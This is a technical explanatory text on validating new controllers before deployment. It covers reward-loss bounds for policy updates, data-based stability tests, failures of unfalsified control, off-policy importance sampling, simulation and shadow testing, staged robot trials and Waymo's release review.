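### Neural controllers fall outside the linear theory

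*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) warns against putting a neural network into the formula for $b$, because the formula needs a response that is the same for small and large signals, which a network does not have. Engineers can replace the network with a linear approximation around an operating point, such as steady driving at 100 km/h, but the result describes only behaviour near that point and does not cover emergency braking.

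Wafi also gives a test for the network itself. It uses only a limit on how steeply the network's output can change with its input, so one calculation covers every retrained network that stays within the limit and gives zero output at the target. However, the test works only for plants that are stable without a controller, which rules out a balancing robot or a quadrotor.

*Homotopy for the ν-gap* proves that the winding-number condition is equivalent to the existence of a certain kind of continuous path between two systems. That description does not depend on linearity, so it may offer a way to extend the ν-gap to nonlinear controllers.

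### How much reward a policy update can lose

Reinforcement learning has a bound that applies to neural networks, but it concerns reward, not stability. The controller here chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Its return $J$ is the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

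The advantage $A(x,u)$ is the gain from taking action $u$ once in state $x$ and then going back to the current controller, compared with using the current controller throughout. An obvious forecast $L(C')$ of the candidate's return is the current controller's return plus the average advantage of the candidate's actions over the states the current controller visits. The forecast can be wrong because the candidate will visit different states.

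Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this problem by changing the controller gradually. Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes the old and new controllers, so that in each state the new one acts only with a small probability $\alpha$. John Schulman and colleagues extended the resulting bound in 2015 to any pair of randomised controllers:

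$$J(C') \ge L(C') - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage over all states and actions. The distance $\alpha$ is the largest amount of probability that the update moves from some actions to others in any one state.

The penalty comes from counting disagreements:

1. In any state, the two controllers can be made to choose the same action with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The candidate's average advantage there is therefore at most $2\alpha\varepsilon$ in size.
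2. After $t$ steps, the two controllers have disagreed at least once with probability at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. Only then can they be in different states.
3. The forecast's error at step $t$ is therefore at most $4\alpha\varepsilon\,[1-(1-\alpha)^t]$. Adding these errors up, with weights $\gamma^t$, gives a total no larger than the penalty.

The penalty grows with the square of $\alpha$ because the candidate has to act differently from the current controller once to reach different states, and then again in those states. The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ reflects how long the effects last.

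With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an update with $\alpha = 0.01$ has a penalty of about 4 units of return out of a possible 100. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the penalty is 99, so the bound is practically useless. Rounding up in the last step inflates both penalties, and the exact sum gives about 2 and 17.

Assuming $\varepsilon = 1$ is optimistic for a dangerous plant, where a single action can matter much more and the bound is therefore weaker. If one wrong action can cause a crash that ends all future reward, $\varepsilon$ can be close to 100. The penalty at $\alpha = 0.01$ is then nearly 400, and keeping it at 4 requires $\alpha = 0.001$.

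It is also useless for deterministic controllers. If two such controllers choose different actions in even one state, $\alpha$ is 1, whether the actions differ by 1% or are full braking and full throttle. The ν-gap distinguishes these cases, but only for linear controllers.

Schulman and colleagues found that the theoretical penalty allowed only very small updates. Their practical algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, instead limits the average divergence between the old and new controllers to a value chosen by hand. This allows larger updates, but the guarantee no longer holds.

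Even the original guarantee requires accurate advantages, which a learning system has to estimate. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), errors in these estimates often misdirect updates when the estimates come from a neural network or another approximation. An update may then look like an improvement only because the estimates for some actions are too high.

### An average return can hide accidents

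Suppose the current controller earns a return of 90 on every drive and never crashes. A candidate replacement crashes on one drive in 200, earning 0, and earns 91 on the rest. Its average return is $0.995 \times 91 \approx 90.5$, which is higher than the current controller's, so even a perfect guarantee that updates never reduce average return would not rule it out.

Engineers can apply the same kind of bound to a separate safety measure, such as the number of accidents. Constrained policy optimisation, which reduced the simulated cheetah's speeding, does this. But the penalty is then measured in accidents, and a bound that allows four extra accidents is too loose to be useful when the target is one accident per million drives.

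Counting disagreements also gives a bound on accidents. Over $N$ decisions, the two controllers can be made to act identically except with probability $1-(1-\alpha)^N$, so the probability of an accident cannot rise by more than that. For an approach with 100 decisions and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 63%. To keep the increase below one in a million, $\alpha$ would have to be about $10^{-8}$, which makes the candidate practically the same as the current controller. A useful bound needs to account for which states an update affects, because changing an action on an empty road is much less dangerous than making the same change 40 m from another car.

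## Judging a candidate from data recorded under the current controller

A bound based only on the size of a change has to allow for the worst change of that size. Engineers usually have more information than that, because they have a record of the current controller's measurements and commands. The record shows how the real plant responds, but only to the commands that the current controller gave. For a linear plant, this can be enough to tell whether a candidate would be stable without connecting it. For other plants, engineers can reweight the recorded runs to estimate how the candidate would score, provided that the current controller sometimes did what the candidate would do.

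### Testing stability without connecting the candidate

*Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data* (Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues, 2009) gives a stability test for linear plants whose properties stay fixed. Engineers add a test signal $r$ to the loop while the current controller runs, and record the command $u$ and the plant's output $y$. They then evaluate the candidate by calculation from this recording, without running it on the plant.

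The calculation treats each controller as a ratio of two stable filters, $C = U/V$. A constant gain $k$, for example, has $U = k$ and $V = 1$. The current controller chooses its command so that

$$V_0 u + U_0 y = r.$$

The engineers then pass the same recording through the candidate's filters:

$$z = V_1 u + U_1 y.$$

The result, $z$, is the test signal that would have made the candidate produce exactly the recorded $u$ and $y$. If $P$ is the unknown plant, the map from $r$ to $z$ is

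$$T = \frac{V_1 + U_1 P}{V_0 + U_0 P}.$$

$T$ is stable because the current loop is stable. In the candidate's loop, $z$ would be the input, so running the candidate inverts $T$. The candidate's loop is therefore stable exactly when $1/T$ is stable. Dehghani and colleagues turn this into two conditions on the frequency response of $T$. $T$ must not be zero at any frequency, and its phase must be the same at zero and at infinite frequency, because each unstable mode in the candidate's loop would shift the phase by half a turn between those frequencies. If there are several measurements and commands, $T$ is a matrix and the conditions apply to its determinant, $\det T$.

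Take a plant whose output grows by itself, $\dot y = y + u$, with a controller $u = r - ky$. The current gain is 2, which gives the stable loop $\dot y = -y + r$. A candidate with a gain of 0.5 would give $\dot y = 0.5y + r$, so a disturbance would double every 1.4 seconds. To test the candidate, engineers change $r$ from 0 to 1 while the current controller is running. The output settles at 1 and the command at −1, so $z = u + 0.5y$ settles at −0.5, and $T$ is therefore −0.5 at zero frequency. At very high frequencies $T$ is 1, because the plant hardly responds at those frequencies and the filters are scaled to match there. The candidate fails because $T$ changes sign between zero and high frequency, which is a phase change of half a turn.

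This step test takes one experiment, and disturbances that die out do not affect the result. But it can only reject candidates, not confirm them, because a growing oscillation counts as two unstable modes and shifts the phase by a full turn, so $z$ still settles at a positive value. *Verifying stabilizing controllers via closed-loop noisy data* (Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues) relates a step response that starts in the wrong direction to an odd number of steadily growing modes. A check based on this relation also misses growing oscillations.

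Dehghani, Anderson and Kennedy try the test on a simulated plant and two candidates in *Practical Novel Tests for Ensuring Safe Adaptive Control*. The first candidate raised the controller's gain by about 19%. Its $z$ settled at −0.0711, so the test rejected it, and a calculation with the true plant confirmed that the loop would have been unstable. Disturbances would have doubled only about every 51 seconds, so a short trial could easily have missed the instability. The second candidate lowered the gain by about 35% and was stable. A limit on the size of the change would have favoured the unstable candidate, because its change was smaller.

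### Why a small change needs little data

The step test did not reject the second candidate, so it needed the full phase test. In principle that means measuring $T$ at every frequency, but $T$ can be split into 1 and a remainder $T'$. If both controllers are stable by themselves, the remainder is

$$T' = (C_1 - C_0)\,\frac{P}{1 + C_0 P}.$$

The fraction is the current loop's response from $r$ to $y$. It fades at high frequencies because a physical plant cannot follow very fast signals, so $T'$ fades too. Above some frequency $\omega_0$, the size of $T'$ stays below 1, which keeps $T$ less than 1 away from the number 1, so $T$ can neither reach zero nor circle it. Engineers therefore only need to measure the phase of $T$ up to $\omega_0$, round its value there to the nearest whole turn, and compare the result with the phase at zero frequency.

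In the example with the self-growing plant, the size of $T'$ is $|k-2|/\sqrt{1+\omega^2}$. For a candidate gain of 1.5, it never exceeds 0.5, so the candidate passes without any phase measurement. A gain of 5 requires data up to 2.8 radians per second, and a gain of 10 requires data up to 7.9.

The rounding makes the test tolerant of noise. For the second candidate above, $T'$ was smaller than 1 beyond 0.691 radians per second, and the phase there was −36.7°. The nearest whole turn is zero, which matches the phase at zero frequency, so the candidate passes. Only an error of more than 140° would have changed the result. For a different example, Dehghani and colleagues judge that errors of about 3 decibels in size (roughly 40%) and 30° in phase would not have mattered. The test tolerates less error for plants with more inputs, because the phases of several modes add up. With $n \ge 2$ test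 inputs, the limit on the largest eigenvalue of $T'$ is $\sin(\pi/n)$, which is 1 for two inputs and 0.71 for four.

The weakest assumption is probably that engineers know $\omega_0$. They estimate it from roughly how fast the current loop responds, and assume that the plant does nothing unexpected above it. A resonance in the unmeasured range could make the test accept an unstable candidate. The plant must also be linear, which rules out emergency braking, where the brakes are already at their limit. Dehghani and colleagues mention extensions to nonlinear plants and to measures such as overshoot, but the test described here covers only stability.

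*Data-driven controller validation* (van Heusden, Karimi and Bonvin, 2009) also describes a model-free test. According to the paper, a controller that passes is guaranteed to stabilise the plant if the recording is infinitely long. With a finite, noisy recording, engineers can only estimate whether a controller meets the test's condition, so they have to add a safety margin and will reject some good controllers. The test has two settings for adjusting the balance between reliability and the number of good controllers rejected.

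### How unfalsified control connected the wrong controller

In the 1990s, Michael Safonov and colleagues proposed unfalsified control, a more ambitious use of recorded data. It starts with a set of candidates, at least one of which must be stabilising, and discards those that the data show would not meet the performance specification. It needs no model of the plant, and the plant can be nonlinear.

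For each candidate, the algorithm computes a fictitious reference $\tilde r$, the target that would have made that candidate produce the recorded signals. For a gain $k$ acting on the error, $u = k(r-y)$, this is $\tilde r = u/k + y$. It is the signal $z$ from the stability test, apart from a scale factor. The algorithm then gives the candidate a cost,

$$\max_{\tau \le t} \frac{\|u\|_\tau^2 + \|\tilde r - y\|_\tau^2}{\|\tilde r\|_\tau^2 + \alpha},$$

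where $\|\cdot\|_\tau^2$ adds up the square of a signal until time $\tau$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If another candidate's cost is lower than the active controller's by more than a small threshold, the algorithm switches.

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, found a simple case in which this goes wrong. The plant is the self-growing one above, the reference is a sine wave of amplitude 1, and the two candidates are a stabilising gain of 2 and a destabilising gain of 0.5. The algorithm starts with the gain of 2 and switches to 0.5 after five seconds.

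A steady-state calculation that ignores $\alpha$ explains the choice. With the active controller's gain of 2, the command has amplitude 2 and the error has amplitude 1, so the cost is $(2^2 + 1^2)/1^2 = 5$. With the bad controller's gain of 0.5, the fictitious reference has amplitude $\sqrt{10}$ and the fictitious error has amplitude 4, so the cost is lower, at $(2^2 + 4^2)/10 = 2$.

The recorded signals are well behaved because the good controller kept them so. The fictitious reference is constructed so that it would have led the bad controller to produce those same signals, so the algorithm tests the bad controller on a reference that does not trigger its instability. Wonghong and Engell explain in *Application of a New Scheme for Adaptive Unfalsified Control to a CSTR* that the fictitious reference contains a zero exactly where the loop has its unstable pole, and the two cancel.

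Once the bad controller is connected, its cost rises and the algorithm eventually switches back. How long this takes depends on the plant's state at the start:

| Initial state | Time with the destabilising controller | Largest command |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 s | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 s | 54.65 |
| 10 | 20 s | 7,483 |
| 120 | 35 s | 1,228,000 |

Later papers quote the last figure, which depends on a start very far from the target. The large initial state causes a burst of strong commands while the good controller is active. Since the cost is a maximum over time, it can never fall, so the good controller's cost stays high after the burst. The algorithm then drops the bad controller only after its cost rises even higher. The algorithm still connects the bad controller when the intervals between decisions are shorter. From an initial state of 0 with one second between decisions, it switched four times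 and had the bad controller connected for seven seconds in total.

These results are consistent with the theorem behind unfalsified control, which guarantees that the algorithm ends up with a stabilising controller after finitely many switches. It did so in every run. But the theorem doesn't limit what happens before then, and on a physical plant a command of a million is likely to end the experiment. The stability test would have rejected the gain of 0.5 after a single step, using the same kind of data and essentially the same signal, though it has the advantage of assuming a linear plant. Dehghani and colleagues point out that other algorithms with no prior knowledge of the plant may do no better than unfalsified control.

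### What later work repaired

Wonghong and Engell base the cost on the real reference. They use the fictitious reference and error to work out how the candidate's loop turns any reference into an error, then apply that relation to the reference the plant received. With perfect data of unlimited length, a destabilising candidate's cost tends to infinity for almost every reference. The calculation fails if the signals vary too little, so they run it only after a change of reference. It also needs data recorded under one controller for about as long as the loop takes to settle.

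Chen and Anderson (2012), in *A Combined Multiple Model Adaptive Control Scheme*, monitor both how well each of several candidate models predicts the plant and how well the active controller performs, so that each check can cover the weaknesses of the other.

Sun and Jadbabaie (2026), in *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control*, assume that the plant matches one of $N$ known linear models, each with its own controller. Their algorithm finds the matching controller in a number of steps that grows as $N \log^2 N$, while their earlier method needed about $N^2$. After each short trial, the algorithm estimates the plant's initial state and subtracts its effect. It therefore does not penalize a controller for taking over a badly disturbed plant, which is the mistake that made the counterexample so severe.

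However, the algorithm tries every controller once before it starts to choose, including the destabilising ones. Its instability check is guaranteed to detect a destabilising controller in one trial with probability at least 2/5, so some may need several trials. The method bounds the damage from connecting bad controllers but does not avoid connecting them. This may be acceptable for a plant that can tolerate brief instability, but not for a car.

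### Screening retuned controllers against many models

Another approach is to fit many models to the recorded data and require the candidate to work on nearly all of them. *UQ-ACE* (Guerrero, González and Rojas, 2026) does this for controllers that no longer meet their performance requirements. The method looks for the smallest change to the controller's settings that would meet the requirements again, trying promising settings on the plant one at a time. Before each trial, it draws 1,000 models from a probability distribution fitted to the data so far. The trial goes ahead only if at least 97% of the models predict a stable loop.

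They tested this on a simulated compressor with a four-parameter controller, starting from records of 30 earlier controllers. They ran the search 100 times for each of three faulty settings. The search connected an unstable controller between 0.22 and 0.42 times per run on average without the screen, and never with it. The screened search also needed fewer trials, 19 to 21 instead of 30 to 34, and found a working controller slightly more often.

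The screen rejected about eight candidates per run, far more than the number of unstable trials it prevented. In a second experiment, where the method used only the compressor's output, the screen rejected two to four candidates per run even though the unscreened search connected no unstable ones. Most of the rejected controllers were probably stable, although the counts are not strictly comparable because the screened and unscreened searches follow different paths.

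The 97% threshold is also less reliable than it looks, because the estimated probability of stability depends on the prior (the assumption about which models are plausible before any data arrive). When Guerrero and colleagues repeated the calculation for one candidate with a different prior, the estimate fell from 60% to 23%. The typical model hardly changed, but the spread of the models did, and whether a candidate reaches a threshold such as 97% depends on that spread. Both figures are too low to pass, but a candidate near the threshold could pass under one prior and fail under the other. The screen also checks stability only near one operating point.

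*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses a learned controller only when it has enough data. The plant moves between several linear modes with unknown dynamics, and each mode has a known stabilising controller as a fallback. On entering a mode, the algorithm uses its learned controller if it has already spent enough time in that mode, and the fallback otherwise. The time required grows slowly with the total running time. The algorithm also computes how long it must stay in each mode so that rapid switching does not destabilise the plant.

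The proof shows that any controller learned from that much data will stabilise its mode, so nobody has to test each controller individually. The proof requires the initial estimate of every mode to be close to the truth. It does not apply to a plant that engineers know nothing about, or to one that is far from linear.

### Reweighting old runs

The statistical approach drops linearity altogether and estimates the candidate's average return instead of its stability. Both controllers must choose their actions at random. Write $C(u|x)$ for the probability that the current controller takes action $u$ in state $x$, and $C'(u|x)$ for the candidate's. A run $h$ goes through states $x_0, x_1, \dots$ with actions $u_0, u_1, \dots$, and its probability under the current controller is

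$$p(h) = p(x_0) \prod_t C(u_t|x_t)\, p(x_{t+1}|x_t,u_t).$$

Under the candidate, the probability $p'(h)$ has the same form, with $C'$ in place of $C$. Dividing one by the other cancels every term that describes the plant:

$$w(h) = \frac{p'(h)}{p(h)} = \prod_t \frac{C'(u_t|x_t)}{C(u_t|x_t)}.$$

If $G(h)$ is the return of a run, the candidate's expected return is therefore

$$J(C') = \sum_h p'(h)\,G(h) = \sum_h p(h)\,w(h)\,G(h).$$

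The last expression is an average over runs of the current controller, so engineers can estimate it by multiplying each recorded return by its weight $w$ and taking the mean. This method, called importance sampling, is correct on average for any plant, however nonlinear, and requires only the two controllers' action probabilities.

Because $w$ is a product, a few runs can dominate the estimate. Suppose the current controller chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate takes the first with probability 0.9. Each recorded use of the first action multiplies $w$ by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, so after ten such decisions it is $1.8^{10} \approx 357$. The current controller produces a run like this only once in 1,024 attempts, while the candidate would produce one 35% of the time. About a third of the estimate therefore comes from about one run in a thousand. In 1,000 recorded runs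 there is a 38% chance that no such run occurs, and the estimate will then usually be much too low.

The average squared weight shows how fast this gets worse. It is $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$ for one decision and $1.64^{10} \approx 141$ for ten, so by a common rule of thumb 1,000 recorded runs give about as much information as 7 runs of the candidate itself. For 100 decisions it is about $3 \times 10^{21}$, and no feasible number of recorded runs would be enough. As with the stability test, a smaller change takes less data to evaluate. If the candidate takes the first action with probability 0.55, the average squared weight after 100 decisions is only 2.7.

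Several refinements reduce the problem. Engineers can weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, since later decisions cannot have affected it. They can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which adds a small bias but greatly reduces the variation. "Doubly robust" estimators, which Nan Jiang and Lihong Li extended to sequences of decisions in 2016, use a model to predict the return and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. Qiang Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018 replacing the product with a single ratio that compares how often the two controllers visit each state. This removes the exponential growth, but the ratio has to be estimated. When Cameron Voloshin and colleagues compared the main estimators in 2019, the best choice depended on the length of the runs, the difference between the controllers and the quality of the available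 model.

### Requiring confidence in the improvement

An estimate alone is a poor acceptance test because it may be high by luck. In 2015, Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh proposed a stricter procedure called high-confidence policy improvement. It divides the recorded runs into two parts, using the first to choose a candidate and the second to compute a lower bound on the candidate's return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It accepts the candidate if the bound is above the required level, usually the current controller's return. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the current controller stays.

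The data is divided because a search through many candidates tends to find one that fits chance patterns in the data used for the search. The second part played no role in the search, so it provides a fair test, at least the first time it is used. Reusing it for the next candidate weakens the guarantee.

How many runs the test needs depends on the bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited quantities, gives for returns between 0 and 1 and weights up to $w_{\max}$

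$$J(C') \ge \hat J - w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat J$ is the estimate from $n$ runs. To get within 0.1 of the estimate at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150 runs of the candidate itself. With recorded runs and weights up to 357, they would need about 19 million.

Thomas and colleagues therefore use tighter bounds. One cuts off very large weighted returns. If returns are never negative, this can only lower the average, so the result remains a valid lower bound. They also consider Student's $t$-test and the bootstrap, which need much less data but are only approximately valid. With heavily skewed weights, these approximations tend to be cautious, because most samples miss the rare runs with huge weights and so underestimate the return.

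A candidate can have a higher average return and still cause accidents, so engineers can use the same weights to run a second test on the probability of a crash. But they also need to know the probability with which the current controller chose each action, and many plants do not record this. Guerrero and colleagues note that industrial plants often store years of measurements without the controller's settings.

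### Actions that the current controller never took

Importance sampling also requires the current controller to have some chance of taking every action that the candidate might take. Otherwise, the result can be badly misleading.

Suppose the candidate is the 35 m braking rule, and the recordings show a car approaching at 20 m/s under the 45 m rule. Every recorded approach contains a braking command between 45 m and 35 m, where the candidate would never brake. The ratio for that decision is zero, so every run has weight zero and the estimated number of collisions is zero. The candidate appears safe, although it would crash every time. Checking the average weight exposes the error, because it should be about 1 over many runs if the condition holds, and here it is 0.

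No estimator can fill the gap from the data alone. Two plants could respond identically to every action the current controller takes but differently to other actions, so that the candidate works on one and crashes on the other. Both plants would produce the same recordings, so any method would give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. Telling them apart requires an assumption. The stability test works for a controller that has never run because it assumes linearity, which links the plant's response to new commands to its response to old ones. For the car, the equation for braking distance provides this link.

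Adding randomness to the current controller helps only if it then acts like the candidate often enough. With ten decisions per second, the car makes five decisions between 45 m and 35 m. If the current controller held its speed with a probability of 1% at each decision, it would imitate the candidate through the whole band once in ten billion approaches, and that approach would end in a collision.

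In 2019, Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes published safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, a method that lets the candidate differ from the current controller only where there are enough data. The method counts how often each action occurs in each state of the recording. If an action's count is below a threshold, the candidate must take that action with the same probability as the current controller. The method redistributes the remaining probability among the other actions, using a model fitted to the data.

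For example, suppose the current controller takes three actions in some state with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and the recording contains them 210, 87 and 3 times. With a threshold of 20, the third action keeps its probability of 0.01, and whichever of the other two looks better gets the remaining 0.99. In the car's case, the count for holding speed at 40 m is zero, so the candidate must keep braking there, and the method would never propose the 35 m rule.

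It also preserves the current controller's bad choices. If all three recorded uses of the third action had ended in a crash, the candidate would still have to take it 1% of the time. Laroche and colleagues describe a looser version that lets the candidate take a rare action less often than the current controller does, but not more often. In their experiments on small randomly generated problems, the approach did better than earlier methods on average and in the worst cases.

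The method guarantees, with high probability, that the candidate's return is at most a certain amount below the current controller's. This amount shrinks slowly, with the square root of the threshold. With 100 states, 4 actions, returns between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, keeping the error term in the bound below 0.1 at 95% confidence would take a threshold of about 100 million visits to each state and action. In practice people choose a far lower threshold by experiment, and the guarantee is then very weak. The method also needs states whose visits it can count. A car's gap and speed vary continuously and never repeat exactly, so engineers must decide which situations are similar enough to count as the same, even though a gap of 41 m may be safe where one of 39 m is not.

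## Simulation, shadow running and staged release

Recordings made under the current controller cannot show what happens when a car holds its speed at a gap of 40 m, because the current controller always brakes there. To find out, engineers have to let the candidate controller act. They run it first in a simulator, where a collision does no harm, then on the real control computer, then alongside the current controller, then on a few units, and finally on all of them.

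### What a simulator can show

In a simulator, the candidate controller runs in a closed loop, so its own actions affect the states it is tested in. A single simulated approach at 20 m/s is enough to expose the fault in the 35 m braking rule, but a simulator that only repeats slower recorded approaches will miss it. Errors in the plant model, such as assuming a dry road, also carry over into the results.

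Simulated runs are cheap, so engineers can do thousands of them and use the rule that $n$ clean runs bound the failure rate at about $3/n$. To see where the rule comes from, suppose the candidate fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. After $n$ clean runs, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, every $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value left is

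$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A thousand clean runs, such as those of the Car2D controller, therefore put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. Supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours would require three billion clean hours, which a fleet of 1,000 units running day and night would take about 340 years to accumulate.

A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so a bound of 0.3% then requires nearly 1,600 runs in total. The test also often rejects good candidates. A candidate with a true failure rate of 0.1%, well inside the bound, completes 1,000 runs without a failure only 37% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 0.005%.

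### Larger operating regions with a weaker guarantee

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, use clean runs to decide which starting states a neural controller may operate from. They begin with an ellipsoid of states that a Lyapunov function proves safe for a simple linear controller on a linear model of the plant. They train a neural controller for that region and test it in a simulator with random starting states and disturbances. To pass, it needs enough clean runs to show with 99% confidence that at most 1% of runs would fail. That takes 459 clean runs, by the formula above with 0.01 in place of 0.05.

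If a run fails, the method adds that run to the training set, retrains the controller and restarts the test with new random runs. When the controller passes, the method stretches the ellipsoid along one axis and repeats the process, until it can no longer find a controller that passes for a larger region.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the proved one for a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor, which has twelve. If these figures are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, the axes became about 57% longer on average in both cases, and the quadrotor's figure is larger because it has more state variables.

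The guarantee for the larger region is weaker. The proof covers every state in the small ellipsoid for all time, provided the plant behaves like the linear model. The statistical result allows failures from up to 1% of starting states and covers a limited number of steps in one simulator. It also assumes that starting states are spread evenly over the region, so a robot that often starts in that 1% would fail much more often.

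Still, the proof was no better at predicting how the real quadrotor would fly. When a large fan disturbed the flight, both neural controllers that Curcio and colleagues tested completed the course, but the linear controller did not. The linear model left out the fan and much of the quadrotor's real behaviour.

The statistical certificate has the same kind of weakness. Two controllers from the first stage of training had passed the test for the small region, but neither could finish a course in a more detailed simulator, and one crashed. The course may have taken the quadrotor outside that region, so the certificate was not necessarily wrong, but engineers who treated it as general permission to fly would have risked crashing a real quadrotor.

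The test revealed safety failures in controllers that had looked good in training. Four versions of a standard learning method reached similar average rewards on the quadrotor, but the share of starting states in the small region that led them to break the safety limits ranged from 5% to 48%.

### Trying new rules in a simulator first

A controller that keeps learning in service can test each change in a built-in simulator before applying it to the plant. Researchers developed such a design in organic computing, a field that emerged in Germany in the 2000s and studies technical systems that adapt themselves. In 2008, Holger Prothmann and colleagues described a version for traffic lights.

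In the organic design, a lower layer measures the traffic at a junction, chooses signal timings from a set of stored rules, and tracks how well each rule works. When traffic arrives that no rule covers, the lower layer uses the closest existing rule while an upper layer searches for better timings and scores each attempt in a traffic simulator. Only the best result becomes a new rule, so drivers are not exposed to the bad attempts. An ordinary learning system of this type would instead make up a rule at random and try it on the street. The lower layer keeps scoring the new rule in real traffic, and gradually chooses other rules over one that worked only in simulation.

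That correction comes after the rule has controlled the junction, which is tolerable if the result is a traffic jam but not if it is a collision. A search over thousands of candidates also tends to favour those that benefit from the simulator's errors. And if the simulated situations never change, the learner may adapt to those situations and little else. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes that the test cases should evolve along with the system, in competition with it. Curcio and colleagues similarly add failed runs to the training set, then draw new runs for the final test because a test is less useful once the learner has trained on it.

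### The real computer and real measurements

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated plant, which supplies the sensor signals and responds to the commands. This can reveal faults in timing, number formats and connections that a simulation on an office computer can miss because it leaves out the control computer. For example, the 45 m braking rule is unsafe at 20 m/s if half a second passes between decisions. If a new neural network needs that long on the car's own processor, a hardware-in-the-loop test can show the collision, which a simulation that assumes a tenth of a second would miss. But the road and the brakes are still simulated, so errors in their model remain.

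In shadow running, the candidate controller receives live measurements from the real plant instead of a simulated one and computes its actions, but only the current controller's actions are carried out. Engineers can see whether the candidate handles real sensor noise, whether its software runs fast enough, and how often it disagrees with the current controller. Shadow running also exposes the candidate to situations that nobody thought to simulate. Because the candidate's actions are never applied, it is not tested in the states those actions would have caused.

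Suppose the 35 m rule runs in shadow mode alongside the 45 m rule while a car closes on another at 20 m/s. The current controller brakes at 45 m, while the candidate would hold its speed. After about half a second the gap is 35 m, and the candidate also calls for full braking. By then the current controller has slowed the car to 17.3 m/s, and it can stop in 30 m. The log shows half a second of disagreement, then a correct decision with 5 m to spare. If the candidate had been in control, the car would still have been closing at 20 m/s when the gap reached 35 m, and it would have crashed.

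More shadow running would only produce more logs like this one. Engineers can learn much more from the disagreement by copying the state at 45 m into a simulator and letting the candidate take over from there. The simulation then starts from a realistic situation and shows what would follow, though the simulator also has to predict how other drivers would react.

### Twenty-five attempts on a working robot

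At some point the candidate has to control the real plant. The robot system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* gives each candidate a trial window of up to 25 attempts at the robot's normal task. The current controller and some scripted motions stay available as fallbacks. To replace the current controller, the candidate has to pass three checks:

- The robot's overall success rate may be at most 10 percentage points below its recent rate with the current controller.
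- For each skill that an earlier update added, the candidate's completion rate may be at most 10 points below the current controller's.
- A language model reads the logs and must confirm that the candidate itself performed the skills it was trained to improve.

If any check fails, the system reverts to the current controller. After the candidate has taken part in five attempts, the system can also end the trial early if the candidate keeps failing at its main skill. If the candidate takes part in fewer than five attempts in the whole window, the system discards it for lack of evidence.

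The designers tried this on ten simulated tasks, and the checks rejected 5 of 12 candidates. The final controllers succeeded in 73.8% of new test situations, compared with 64.8% for a version that never updated its controller and 65.8% for one that retrained every 30 attempts and adopted every result. All three versions averaged about 90% on the three tasks where the full system never retrained, so the gain came from the other seven. On three of the four tasks where the checks rejected the first candidate, adopting every result did worse than never updating.

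On a real robot, with windows of ten attempts, the system adopted one candidate and rejected another. The adopted candidate raised the success rate on its task from 35% to 70% in 20 test attempts.

A window of 25 attempts catches only large losses. Suppose the current success rate is 70%, and the candidate therefore needs at least 15 successes to pass the first check. If the candidate's true rate is also 70%, it fails about 10% of the time. If its true rate is only 50%, it passes 21% of the time, or 38% with a window of ten attempts. The other two checks may catch some of these bad candidates, but the second check excludes any skill that the candidate used fewer than five times during the window, so the robot can lose a rarely used skill without anyone noticing.

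When the system reverts to the old network, it also has to update the notes that the program directing the robot keeps on what works. During a trial, that program may note that the new network is bad at grasping. If the new network is rejected, the note no longer describes the network in use, so the system marks it as unverified and the robot can test the skill again.

### How Waymo approves and releases software

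The robot's designers could try bad candidates because a dropped cup does little harm. The driverless-taxi company Waymo cannot experiment so freely, and it does much more checking before release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's process, which uses twelve criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the same review covers safety-relevant software updates, new cities and new vehicle models. Waymo was still directing readers to these criteria in September 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

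Several criteria compare the candidate's predicted behaviour with a benchmark. For example, engineers simulate conflicts that other road users cause and compare the outcomes with those of a reference driver, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human. They also predict collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compare these rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases. Other criteria concern traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, and stops that hold up other vehicles. Some concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have dealt with every relevant bug.

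At Waymo, the person responsible for each method writes a report on the candidate release. A committee of senior leaders then makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a candidate that narrowly misses. But Favarò and colleagues publish none of the numbers, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the process is. No single criterion formally outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases.

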